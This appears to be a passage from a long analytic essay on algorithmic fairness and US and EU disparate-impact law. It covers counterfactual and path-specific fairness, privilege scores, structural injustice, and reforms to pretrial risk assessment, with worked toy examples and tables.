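In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026), which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money.

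The most detailed legal case for the policy is a June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The opinion addressed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office's main argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for the difference will choose staff with race in mind, and that the government may not pressure private firms into doing what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

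The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job-related. It requires workers to prove that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. It also condemns an EEOC regulation that encourages employers to consider the effects of "discrimination by other persons or institutions", a phrase that exactly describes history 2. On this reading, a worker in B whose school left them without a diploma would find it very hard to bring the kind of claim that succeeded in *Griggs*.

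*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the abstract of a reply by the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson. They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportions and that the opinion offers no evidence that the statute forces employers to discriminate. The opinion does cite New Haven's conduct, but the Supreme Court found that the city had no good reason to fear liability. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that employers respond to the fear whether or not it is justified.

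In a study of hiring software, Hertweck and colleagues report that vendors treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint, although it is only a rule of thumb. Vendors therefore face real pressure to equalise selection rates. But they can respond by removing a useless requirement for everybody, which is what *Griggs* was meant to encourage, and the study does not show that they prefer individual applicants because of their race.

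Other agencies have followed the same policy.

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department announced in July that it would treat policies that harm one group of students disproportionately as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional, as Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reported. The old standard had mattered most for school discipline.
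- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its reasons, which were that they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to decide by race.
- By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

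None of this repeals the 1991 statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, and Kim and Johnson add that it does not bind the courts. In late 2026, an employer therefore faces little risk of a federal disparate-impact investigation, but a rejected applicant can still sue. The employer also risks a claim from applicants outside B if it changes its predictor to raise B's selection rate.

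### Remedies open to the employer

The two systems differ less over the simplest corrections than over measures that take group membership into account.

| Measure | European Union | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a mismeasured label with a reliable test | Allowed, and perhaps necessary to justify a gap | Allowed |
| Drop a requirement that the job does not need | Required if it disadvantages a protected group | Required by *Griggs*, which federal agencies now read narrowly |
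| Take the top share from each school | Allowed if proportionate | Allowed so far, but contested |
| Prefer one group among equally qualified candidates | Allowed if not automatic | Doubtful |
| Set a separate cutoff for each racial group | Usually direct discrimination | Illegal for employment tests |

The American dispute over ranking within schools is about motive. Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, began reserving places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. An appeals court upheld the policy, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Office of Legal Counsel sides with a justice who dissented from that decision, and holds that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The Texas law could face the same objection, although it has been in force for almost thirty years.

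Training is the remedy best suited to history 2, and the highest courts of both systems have allowed employers to reserve training places for a disadvantaged group. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court of Justice let the German state of Hesse reserve at least half its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the American Supreme Court let an aluminium company reserve half the places in its craft training programme for black employees until the black share of its craftworkers matched that of the local workforce. At its Louisiana plant, fewer than 2% of skilled craftworkers were black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. Craft unions had long excluded black workers, so few had the experience the plant required.

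*Weber* remains a precedent, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions have undermined it. A cautious American employer in history 2 would instead offer training to anyone from an underfunded school, regardless of group. This program would reach fewer members of B for the same money, but it would select people by the disadvantage the training is meant to remedy.

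## Estimating how people would have fared without the injustice

An employer that offers training to applicants from underfunded schools still has to choose among them, and their schooling has lowered their test scores. One response is to estimate what each applicant would have scored with a decent education and rank them by that estimate. This requires a theory of how schooling affects scores, because the records contain only the scores applicants actually got.

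### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the simplest graph for history 2, group membership affects which school people attend, and the school affects their test scores:

group → school → test score ← everything else

"Everything else" covers talent, effort, luck and any other influence that does not depend on the group. To turn the graph into a model, an analyst writes an equation for each effect. Suppose that

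test score = 70 − 10 × W + U

where W is 1 for someone who attended an underfunded school and 0 for anyone else, and U is the sum of everything else. Suppose also that everyone in B attended an underfunded school and nobody in A did.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. Setting W to 0 for everybody represents giving all applicants well-funded schools. Comparing people who attended each kind of school can give a different estimate of the effect of funding. Suppose underfunded schools took more children from poor families, and poverty also lowered scores in other ways. Pupils at those schools might score 15 points less on average, even though a better school would add only 10.

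A counterfactual applies an intervention to a particular person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) computes counterfactuals with a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

1. Work out the person's U from the file. An applicant from B scored 62, and 62 = 70 − 10 + U, so U is 2.
2. Set W to 0.
3. Recalculate the score with the same U, which gives 70 + 2 = 72.

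The employer then treats the applicant's 62 as a 72.

### How someone would have performed and how they will perform

If the test measures skill, the applicant still has the skills of someone who scored 62. A hospital hiring a surgeon has to judge applicants by how well they can operate now, because mistakes would harm patients. A bank offering a loan with fixed repayments likewise has to judge applicants by how likely they are to make those repayments.

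The corrected score is a better guide when the institution can supply what the school did not, as with scholarships, university places and jobs that come with training. It shows who was disadvantaged and gives some idea of how much they could learn. But the employer also needs to estimate how well the applicant will perform after the training. If the course recovers 7 of the 10 lost points, the employer should expect the applicant to reach 69, not the corrected score of 72.

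Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for what would happen if an institution made a different decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* gives the example of counterfactual equalised odds, which requires a college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. This criterion covers rejected applicants, whose outcomes the college never sees, but it takes their schooling as given. In history 2, only 300 people in B would do the job well if hired, so an employer could satisfy the criterion by hiring those 300 and the 500 in A.

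### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues' own criterion concerns a change of group. A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person would face the same probabilities of each prediction had they belonged to another group. Writing G for the group and X for everything else on file, the condition is

P(Ŷ[G ← g] = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ[G ← g′] = y | X = x, G = g)

for every prediction y and every other group g′. The arrow marks an intervention on the group. U stays the same, but everything that depends on the group changes with it. The applicant from B with a 62 must therefore get the same prediction as a counterpart from A with a 72. Ranking people by their raw scores violates the criterion, while ranking them by U satisfies it.

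The simplest way to comply is to use only information that group membership does not affect. Ignoring group membership may not be enough. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. If it knows both race and colour, it can allow for the difference in taste and estimate aggressiveness fairly.

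A perfect predictor of the labels fails counterfactual fairness whenever group membership affects the labels. Kusner and colleagues argue that enforcing equal true positive rates cannot remedy a lack of opportunity that people suffered before the data existed. Counterfactual fairness changes the target to how people would have fared without the injustice. In history 2, 500 people in each group would have been qualified with equal schools. The base rates for that target are equal, so the conflict between calibration and equal error rates disappears.

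Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, and assumed that race and sex affected all three measures. One fair model inferred each student's underlying "knowledge", which they assumed was independent of race and sex. Another removed the part of undergraduate grades and LSAT scores that race and sex predicted, and based its predictions on the rest. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the other fair model. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because the error was measured against actual grades, which the fair models treat as biased.

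Subtracting a group average is cruder than correcting for each person's school. Suppose a fifth of B had attended well-funded schools. B's average loss would be 8 points, so the method would add 8 to everyone in B. People from underfunded schools, who lost 10 points, would get 2 too few, and people from well-funded schools would get 8 points they had not lost. The method also gives both groups the same average, which brings it close to demographic parity. Loftus and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity.

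*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* proves that if a college values both graduation and diversity, following causal fairness rules will almost always give it fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could get by pursuing those two aims directly. Under one prominent definition of causal fairness, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability.

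The toy model shows how a rule against group effects can lead to a lottery. Suppose luck also affects scores, so that a 62 in B corresponds to a range of possible scores in A, and each of those corresponds to a range in B. The admission chance at any score must then equal an average of the chances across the corresponding range. The highest chance can equal such an average only if every chance in the range is just as high. Repeating the argument shows that every score must have the same chance. The original model avoids this result because each score in B has exactly one counterpart in A.

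The comparison also assumes that the college may openly consider group membership, which American law now forbids. A college that wanted to make up for bad schools, whatever the effect on graduation, would not judge success by those two aims alone.

### Letting some routes count

Group membership can affect a decision by several routes, and some may be acceptable. In 1973, the University of California at Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Most of the gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to the selective ones. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat gender's effect through choice of department as fair. A decision meets their criterion if it would have been the same had the person's group been different only along the unfair routes.

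Which routes are unfair is a moral question. Loftus and colleagues point out that the researchers who analysed Berkeley's figures thought upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. On that view, the route through choice of department is also unfair, although the admissions staff did not cause the unfairness.

In the employer's case, worse schooling might lower scores in two ways. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points reflect skills the school did not teach, and 4 reflect a lack of coaching in exam technique. Such coaching raises scores without improving anyone's work. The employer can correct for both effects, for the lack of coaching alone, or for neither.

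| | Applicant from A | Applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 68 | 62 |
| Score with equal coaching | 68 | 66 |
| Score with equal schooling | 68 | 72 |

The middle row is the best guide to present skill, so an employer that needs someone who can start work immediately should use it and choose the applicant from A. The applicant from B is ahead in the last row, which is better suited to filling a training place. The coaching correction fixes a measurement error, while the other 6 points correct for an outcome that injustice caused.

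Chiappa and Gillam's method subtracts only the effect of the unfair routes from a prediction and keeps everything else known about the person. Some earlier methods averaged over every measurement that an unfair route had affected. An employer using one of those methods would have to ignore the whole test, including the 2 points by which this applicant outperformed others from similar schools.

### Privilege scores

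In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to measure how much each person gains or loses compared with a fair world, which they define as one where race or sex has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome.

privilege score = probability in the real world − probability in the fair world

The analyst assumes a causal graph and adjusts the features and outcomes that group membership affects. They then train one model on the original data and another on the adjusted data, and subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. Repeating the procedure on random resamples gives a confidence interval.

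In a fictional example, a bank rejects Amina's mortgage application because its model gives her a 30% chance of repaying. Her chance in the fair world is 97%, so her privilege score is −0.67. The method divides this score among the routes by removing gender's effect on one feature at a time and averaging over the possible orders. Gender's effect on her field of study accounts for −0.25, and its effect on her chance of a leadership job accounts for −0.12. The bank might defend these two as legitimate signs of credit risk, but it would have more trouble explaining the remaining −0.30, which comes from neither.

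But if the real-world model is accurate, 70% of applicants like Amina will default. Her score supports subsidising her repayments more than it supports giving her an ordinary loan.

Bothmann and colleagues also analysed real data, including 14,758 mortgage records from Louisiana in 2022 and 22,407 law students' results in the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. These are the average scores for the disadvantaged group, with the contribution of each route.

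| Non-white mortgage applicants | | Black law students | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | −0.033 | LSAT score | −0.111 |
| Purpose of loan | −0.024 | Undergraduate grades | −0.022 |
| Debt relative to income | −0.010 | | |
| Unexplained | −0.183 | Unexplained | −0.015 |
| Total | −0.249 | Total | −0.149 |

Among mortgage applicants with the same recorded features, white applicants' scores were 0.22 higher than non-white applicants' in Louisiana, 0.10 higher in Wisconsin and 0.04 higher in New York County. The outcome was whether the lender made the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The recorded features leave almost three quarters of Louisiana's total gap unexplained. That part might reflect discrimination by lenders or, because the model had no credit histories, financial differences that the data omit.

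For the law students, Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policy should aim to equalise LSAT scores. That does not follow if the scores mainly reflect the effects of earlier schooling, because coaching could then close the gap in scores without helping anyone pass the bar exam.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a test that requires no corrected score. The test concerns structural injustice, disadvantage that institutions and ordinary conduct produce together, often with no single wrongdoer. They compare two systems for directing police patrols. One forecasts crime from past crime data. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to locate a violent crime that somebody has just reported. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have concentrated crime,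 and both make mistakes that harm innocent residents.

Even so, the forecast seems less fair than the cameras. Error rates do not explain this, because the police could set a stricter threshold for acting on forecasts until both systems had the same false positive rate, and the difference between them would still seem to matter. Loi and colleagues attribute that difference to what makes each kind of evidence informative, and they propose a test for it.

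1. Identify the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome.
2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, consider a similar world without it, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.

Camera footage passes the test because a camera would record a crime equally well in a city without the injustice. Past crime data fail where crime clusters because of segregation, but pass in a nightlife district, where crowds and alcohol would attract crime anyway. Loi and colleagues want institutions to be more cautious about punishing people or restricting their freedom based on evidence that fails the test. They think failing the test strengthens the case for using the same evidence to help people, for example by improving street lighting where the data predict crime.

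Medicine provides a closer parallel to hiring. Suppose a scarce drug works less well in patients with type 2 diabetes, which injustice has made more common in one group. Diabetes is acceptable evidence about who will benefit, because it would make the drug less effective even in a just world. Unstable housing is not, since it predicts poor results only because patients without a secure home struggle to store medicines and attend appointments, and a hospital could help them with both.

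By the same reasoning, a reliable skills test passes in history 2, because someone who lacks the skills would do the job badly in any world. A postcode fails if it predicts skill only because school funding is unequal. An employer that replaced postcodes with the skills test would comply fully and still hire only 300 people from B. The proposal therefore rules out some ways of reaching an unequal result, but it allows accurate measurement of a difference that injustice caused.

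The test is also hard to apply when the evidence depends only partly on injustice. Loi and colleagues expect tools like COMPAS to fail it because these tools use information such as past arrests and employment. But past offending would probably predict future offending to some extent even in a just society, and a pass-or-fail test does not measure how much of that connection would remain.

### Auditing schools and neighbourhoods

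The toy model corrected for the effect of a school, while counterfactual fairness and privilege scores correct for race or sex. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue for more attention to causes like the school. They define a social determinant as a socially shaped condition that everyone in a place or institution shares, such as school funding or air quality. A postcode only labels a place, whereas a social determinant is something about the place that a government can change, such as the quality of its schools.

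People of the same race and sex can live in very different conditions. Using 2023 census data for California, Tang and colleagues found that the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. The areas may not have caused this difference, because people with more money can choose where to live. Within one health system, white women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening on average over three years later than those in richer areas, although the system applied the same guideline everywhere.

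In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poorer areas, adopting the richer areas' timing raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461.

Their main theoretical finding is that a remedy based only on race can create a new disadvantage. They model a selective college that reserves places for a minority group. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, and their preparation depends on region but not on race. Because of the reserved places, majority applicants from the poor region can face a higher admission standard than minority applicants from the rich region.

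Suppose the college has 200 places and 1,000 applicants. The minority group has 150 applicants from the poor region and 50 from the rich one, and the majority group has 300 and 500. The college reserves 60 places for the minority group, so it admits 30% of minority applicants and 17.5% of majority applicants. Each group's admission rate is the same in both regions. Scores in the rich region are spread evenly from 40 to 100, and those in the poor region are lower by a fixed amount.

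| Gap between regions | Bar for minority applicants, rich region | Bar for majority applicants, poor region |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 82 | 69.5 |
| 5 points | 82 | 84.5 |

The new disadvantage appears only when the regions become more equal, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox. This pattern depends on how the college fills its places. If the college used a single cutoff for each racial group, the cutoffs at a 20-point gap would be about 67 for the minority and 83 for the majority. Nobody in the poor region scores above 80, so no majority applicant from there would get in, and the harm would be worst when the regions were most unequal. Either way, the quota ignores the disadvantage that poor applicants of both groups share.

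A correction for schooling avoids this problem. It would raise a score of 62 to 72 for anyone from an underfunded school, including members of A, and would not change the scores of B's members from good schools. It also avoids adjusting employment test scores by race, which American law prohibits. But Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out discrimination within regions and schools, and a correction for school funding would miss that too.

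### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Every corrected score depends on a causal model, and different models can fit the same data. Suppose half the pupils at well-funded schools score 70 and half score 80, while half the pupils at underfunded schools score 60 and half score 70. Bad schooling might lower everyone's score by 10 points, or it might lower the stronger pupils' scores by 20 points and not affect the others. A pupil who scored 60 would have scored 70 at a well-funded school under the first model and 80 under the second.

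Even randomly assigning pupils to schools would not show which model is right, because both models predict the same scores for each kind of school, and nobody can observe the same pupil growing up in both kinds. An experiment can establish the average loss, which may be enough to decide how much to spend on schools, but correcting one applicant's score requires a further assumption about individuals.

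Mistakes in the graph can also make the estimates less accurate. When Bothmann and colleagues left one arrow out of the graph in a simulation, the average squared error of their privilege scores rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with one estimation method and from 0.012 to 0.017 with another.

Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions generally can't be falsified, and recommend treating models as provisional. Where experts disagree, a developer can require a predictor to be approximately fair under several models at once. Loftus and colleagues add that an explicit graph at least lets others see and criticize its assumptions.

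### Race as a cause

Some critics object to treating race or sex as a variable in the causal graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, dispute the assumption of modularity, which is that an analyst can change one causal connection without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic. It makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism has apart from Mass, the papacy and belief in the resurrection, because these are part of what Catholicism is. Similarly, they argue, the social expectations that steer women away from mathematics are part of what it means to be a woman in this society, rather than separate effects of a physical trait.

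If attending underfunded schools is part of what makes B the group it is, it is unclear what it means to ask how an applicant from B would have scored as a member of A. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the answer depends on which imagined world counts as similar enough to the real one. They discuss Nora, a Latina applicant rejected for a loan. Whether she would have got it if she were not Latina may depend on whether she keeps her neighbourhood, family and job in the imagined world, and analysts who make different choices about this can reach opposite answers. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the objection to path-specific methods, since they also switch race at the top of a graph and trace the consequences.

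Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which are possible. For example, researchers have changed the race an employer perceives by sending identical applications under different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the common practice of equating the effect of race with the effect of perceived race. In any case, this reply does not help with history 2, where the harm happened in schools, long before an employer perceived anyone's race.

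A better reply is to imagine the injustice removed while keeping each person's race the same. The toy calculation did this by changing the applicant's school but not their group. Loi and colleagues defend their test on the same grounds, that it removes practices such as segregation from the imagined world without changing anyone's race. The objection is therefore stronger against counterfactual fairness and privilege scores than against a correction for schooling.

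This reply does not answer a further point in Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). She argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so detecting discrimination requires a moral theory of what is fair as well as an account of what the social categories mean. Even if a causal estimate shows that bad schooling lowered an applicant's score by 10 points, it does not establish that the employer should be the one to make up the difference.

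### How far away a just world is

A world without the injustice may differ from this one in too many ways for anyone to estimate how a person would have fared in it. Any estimate depends on how far back the changes go, and the data do not determine where to stop. Changing only the applicant's school gives a score of 72. If the applicant's parents had also gone to good schools, they might have earned more and helped more with homework, and the score might have been 78. Going back another generation would change where the family lived, and going back further would eventually change whether the applicant was born at all.

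Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that some counterfactual questions are easy. Eyewitnesses could still describe suspects in a just society. Postcodes would probably stop predicting who repays loans, since they do so now largely because segregation has shaped access to wealth. Loi and colleagues think it would go too far to object that removing segregation would change everything else as well, because how a camera works does not depend on housing policy.

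That reply works better for a yes-or-no question than for a numerical estimate. An employer that corrects scores needs to know how large the loss was, and a realistic estimate will be a range. Suppose the evidence suggests that attending an underfunded school lowers scores by 5 to 15 points, and a training place requires a corrected score of 70. An applicant who scored 66 qualifies anywhere in that range. An applicant who scored 62 qualifies only if the true effect is at least 8 points, so the decision depends on how the employer handles the uncertainty.

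## Changing the decision and the conditions around it

An employer that corrects test scores for bad schooling has to make the same correction next year, because the schools have not changed. Several writers conclude that we should first improve the schools, or make less depend on getting the job, and only then consider what a better predictor could add.

### Young on structural injustice

Much of this work draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She finds nothing affordable near her work, spends her savings on a car so she can live further out, and then cannot pay the deposit on a new flat. Everyone she deals with obeys the law and some are kind to her, yet she and her children face homelessness.

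Structural injustice, in Young's sense, puts a large group at risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. History 2 could easily have this form. Families buy homes near good schools, towns pay for schools out of local property taxes, and employers hire the best-trained applicants. As a result, B's children attend worse schools even if nobody meant to harm them.

Courts usually assign responsibility by finding who caused a harm and was at fault. This works badly for a process in which thousands of people each contribute a little to the harm by acting normally. Young proposes that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. This responsibility concerns the future, so accepting it is not an admission of guilt. How much someone should do depends on their power over the process, what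 they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to an organisation that can act.

Hellman's duty to avoid compounding injustice applies to each decision an employer makes about a victim of that injustice. The responsibility Young describes could instead lead the employer to campaign for school funding while leaving its predictor unchanged. In the foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that anyone who ignores such a responsibility for years should be open to blame, since otherwise nobody has much reason to take it seriously.

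*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies Young's account to algorithms through the story of Mandy, whose situation resembles Sandy's. A technology company's growth has pushed up rents in her city, and her landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more. She applies to a bank that uses the company's algorithm to allocate loans. After public protests, the company makes the algorithm satisfy an equal-opportunity metric. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice.

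The loan may well help Mandy, but it won't lower the rents that made her need it. If nobody builds more homes, extra lending might even push prices up. Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness metrics concern only the local distribution of whatever the algorithm allocates. She wants developers to also take on Young's forward-looking responsibility. Her example is easier than Young's in one respect, because a single powerful company profits from the problem and could clearly do more about it.

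In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) make a similar case about medicine. They treat AI bias as a structural injustice that arises when a system and other social factors together worsen existing inequalities. That description fits the algorithm that used health costs as a measure of illness. Its developer could fix the label but not patients' unequal access to care.

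### Green's three steps

Green turns similar ideas into a procedure he calls substantive algorithmic fairness. It is for people considering an algorithm because they think an existing decision is unfair.

1. **Diagnose the inequality.** Ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, ordinary fairness metrics are an appropriate tool.
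2. **Choose a reform.** An upstream reform narrows the difference between groups before anyone makes a decision. A downstream reform lowers the stakes, so that an unfavourable decision does less damage.
3. **Ask whether an algorithm would help with that reform.** Green expects that it often will not.

Green takes the upstream approach from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, and the downstream one from Joseph Fishkin, a legal scholar who objects to making so much of life depend on a few competitions. Americans keep arguing, for example, over whether colleges should judge all applicants by one standard or give some of them special treatment. Green would reduce the racial gap in schooling (upstream) and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree (downstream), and either reform would leave less to argue about.

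The earlier formula for the selection gap shows what each kind of reform changes. Suppose a positive prediction harms everyone who receives it by the same amount, which we can call the stakes. If TPR and FPR are equal across groups, then

gap in average harm = stakes × (TPR − FPR) × base-rate gap

Upstream reforms reduce the base-rate gap, and downstream reforms reduce the stakes. Equalised odds leaves both as they are.

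### The pretrial case

Green applies the procedure to courts that use risk scores to decide whom to detain before trial. He answers yes to both diagnostic questions, for the reasons he gives when discussing the perfect risk assessment.

His upstream reforms include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, each of which has reduced crime in some studies. He would also repeal laws that criminalized conduct in order to control minorities. Downstream, he would detain fewer people whatever their risk, offer high-risk defendants support instead, and limit the damage detention does to a defendant's trial and later employment.

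To compare the two approaches, suppose a perfect predictor rates 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants high risk, matching Broward County's rearrest rates, and a court detains everyone rated high risk for 30 days. The table gives the average number of days detained per defendant, including those the court releases.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 15.3 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
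| Upstream: black rearrest rate falls to 45% | 13.5 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| Downstream: detention falls to 10 days | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The downstream reform helps both groups and narrows the gap the most here, but black defendants still spend an average of 31% more days in jail than white defendants. An auditor who looked only at that ratio would see no improvement. The upstream reform does reduce the ratio, but it would probably take much longer.

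Green describes his approach as an escape from the impossibility of fairness, but he does not dispute that the theorem still holds as long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Shorter detention makes the choice between metrics matter less, but only equal base rates would make that choice unnecessary.

The effect on public safety is crucial, but Green's evidence on it is only suggestive. Several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending, but other things may have changed at the same time. Better evidence comes from a 2018 study by the economists Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who compared defendants assigned at random to stricter and more lenient judges. Detention prevented some crime in the short term but made later crime more likely, with no net effect. This supports detaining fewer of the defendants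 judges disagree about, but it provides little evidence about those whom every judge would detain.

In the third step, Green finds uses for algorithms that differ greatly from risk scores. Several states use algorithms to clear old criminal records faster. Statistical analysis has exposed how police stop and search minorities. A predictor could also direct support to people at high risk of reoffending. A mistaken offer of support usually does less harm than a mistaken detention, so unequal error rates would matter less. Green still wants institutions to test such tools before using them, because pretrial risk scores increased releases less than their supporters had expected. He blames this largely on judges, who responded to the scores in punitive and racially biased ways.

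### Relational equality

Anderson's own theory of equality is about how people relate to one another. She thinks a just society is one whose members can deal with each other as equals, without domination or exploitation. This doesn't require everyone to have the same amount of everything, but it does require certain basic capabilities, which don't include skills such as being good at cards. People need food and shelter as human beings, an education as participants in the economy, and equal votes as citizens.

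Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, uses this theory to assess pretrial risk scores. She distinguishes two ways a tool can harm one group more. It concentrates injustice if it makes harmful mistakes more often for that group, as COMPAS did with false positives. Equal error rates address this problem, but not compounded injustice, which occurs when the same mistake does more damage because of disadvantages the group already has.

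Zhang's example of compounding is a neighbourhood where many people are already in jail. Each further detention removes another parent, worker or friend from a community that has lost many, and the remaining residents find it harder to support one another. Mostly black neighbourhoods have much higher incarceration rates than mostly white ones, so a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would do more harm to black communities. Zhang concludes that if courts use risk scores at all, they should lower the scores of black defendants. She leaves open whether it would be fairer to abolish pretrial detention.

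This argument depends on how much harm detention causes relative to the harm it prevents. Suppose detaining someone who would have reoffended prevents 100 units of harm, and any detention causes 30. Detention is then worthwhile only if the risk of reoffending is above 30%. If detention causes 45 units of harm in a neighbourhood with high incarceration, the cutoff there should be 45%, and a court should release a defendant with a 40% risk whom it would detain elsewhere. Long similarly allowed that cutoffs might depend on the harm of detention.

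But crime may also do more damage in a neighbourhood that already has a lot of it. If each detention of a future offender prevented 150 units of harm there, the cutoff would return to 30% (45/150). In her example, Zhang reasons that missed offenders are unlikely to harm black communities disproportionately, because the false negative rates are equal. That inference conflicts with her own point that equal error rates can do unequal harm. So whether the cutoff should be higher depends on evidence about both kinds of harm.

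The calculation also concerns neighbourhoods, and race is an imprecise guide to where someone lives. A race-based adjustment would benefit a black defendant from a prosperous suburb but not a white defendant from a heavily policed district. A court could measure local incarceration directly, which would also avoid some of the legal limits on racial classification.

Anderson's theory explains better than error rates do why some uses of algorithms seem degrading. Los Angeles County uses one to decide which homeless people get scarce housing. A lottery would give them all the same chance, but Zhang points out that those who lost would still lack something they need to live as equals. On her view, the county has to provide more housing.

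### Conservative and radical AI

In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) calls an approach to AI conservative if it maintains the existing social order and radical if it aims to transform that order. He intends these as simplified labels, not party positions. He denies that conservatism is always harmful, since parts of the existing order are worth keeping and radical change can be dangerous. He objects to conservatism as an unexamined default because it keeps people from considering alternatives.

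Zajko points out that researchers use "bias" for both inaccuracy and undesirable social patterns. Better data can correct inaccuracy, much as a reliable test would in history 1. Undesirable social patterns are closer to history 2, and people can't tell from the word "bias" what they should want instead.

- **Class.** Lenders could remove all bias from predatory lending by exploiting everyone equally.
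- **Gender.** A system that classifies faces as male or female could be equally accurate for men and women and still have no place for people who are neither.
- **Colonialism.** Treating indigenous Canadians exactly like other citizens can amount to assimilation, when many of them want land, self-government and the survival of their cultures.

These examples show that equality on some measure can be the wrong goal. They are less helpful for choosing between reforms. Fully funding B's schools would change far more than a training scheme would, but an employer can run a training scheme now, and the distinction between conservative and radical does not determine which should come first. A metric that Zajko would class as conservative can also cause substantial change. For the employer with the two-valued score, equalised odds reduced the selection gap from 33 points to 7.

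### Algorithmic reparation

A more direct proposal is to have algorithms favour groups that past injustice has harmed. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) reject the aim of treating groups alike because they think it assumes that society already rewards merit. They would direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived, and take account of how race, gender, class and disability combine.

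Davis and colleagues discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company trained it on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce and removed gender from the inputs, but the tool still learned to mark down applicants for signs of being a woman, such as a degree from a women's college, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would use gender openly to raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower scores for stereotypical signs of being a white man. In criminal justice, they suggest higher risk thresholds for black defendants and adjustments for excessive policing. If an algorithm cannot reduce inequality in this way, they would not use one.

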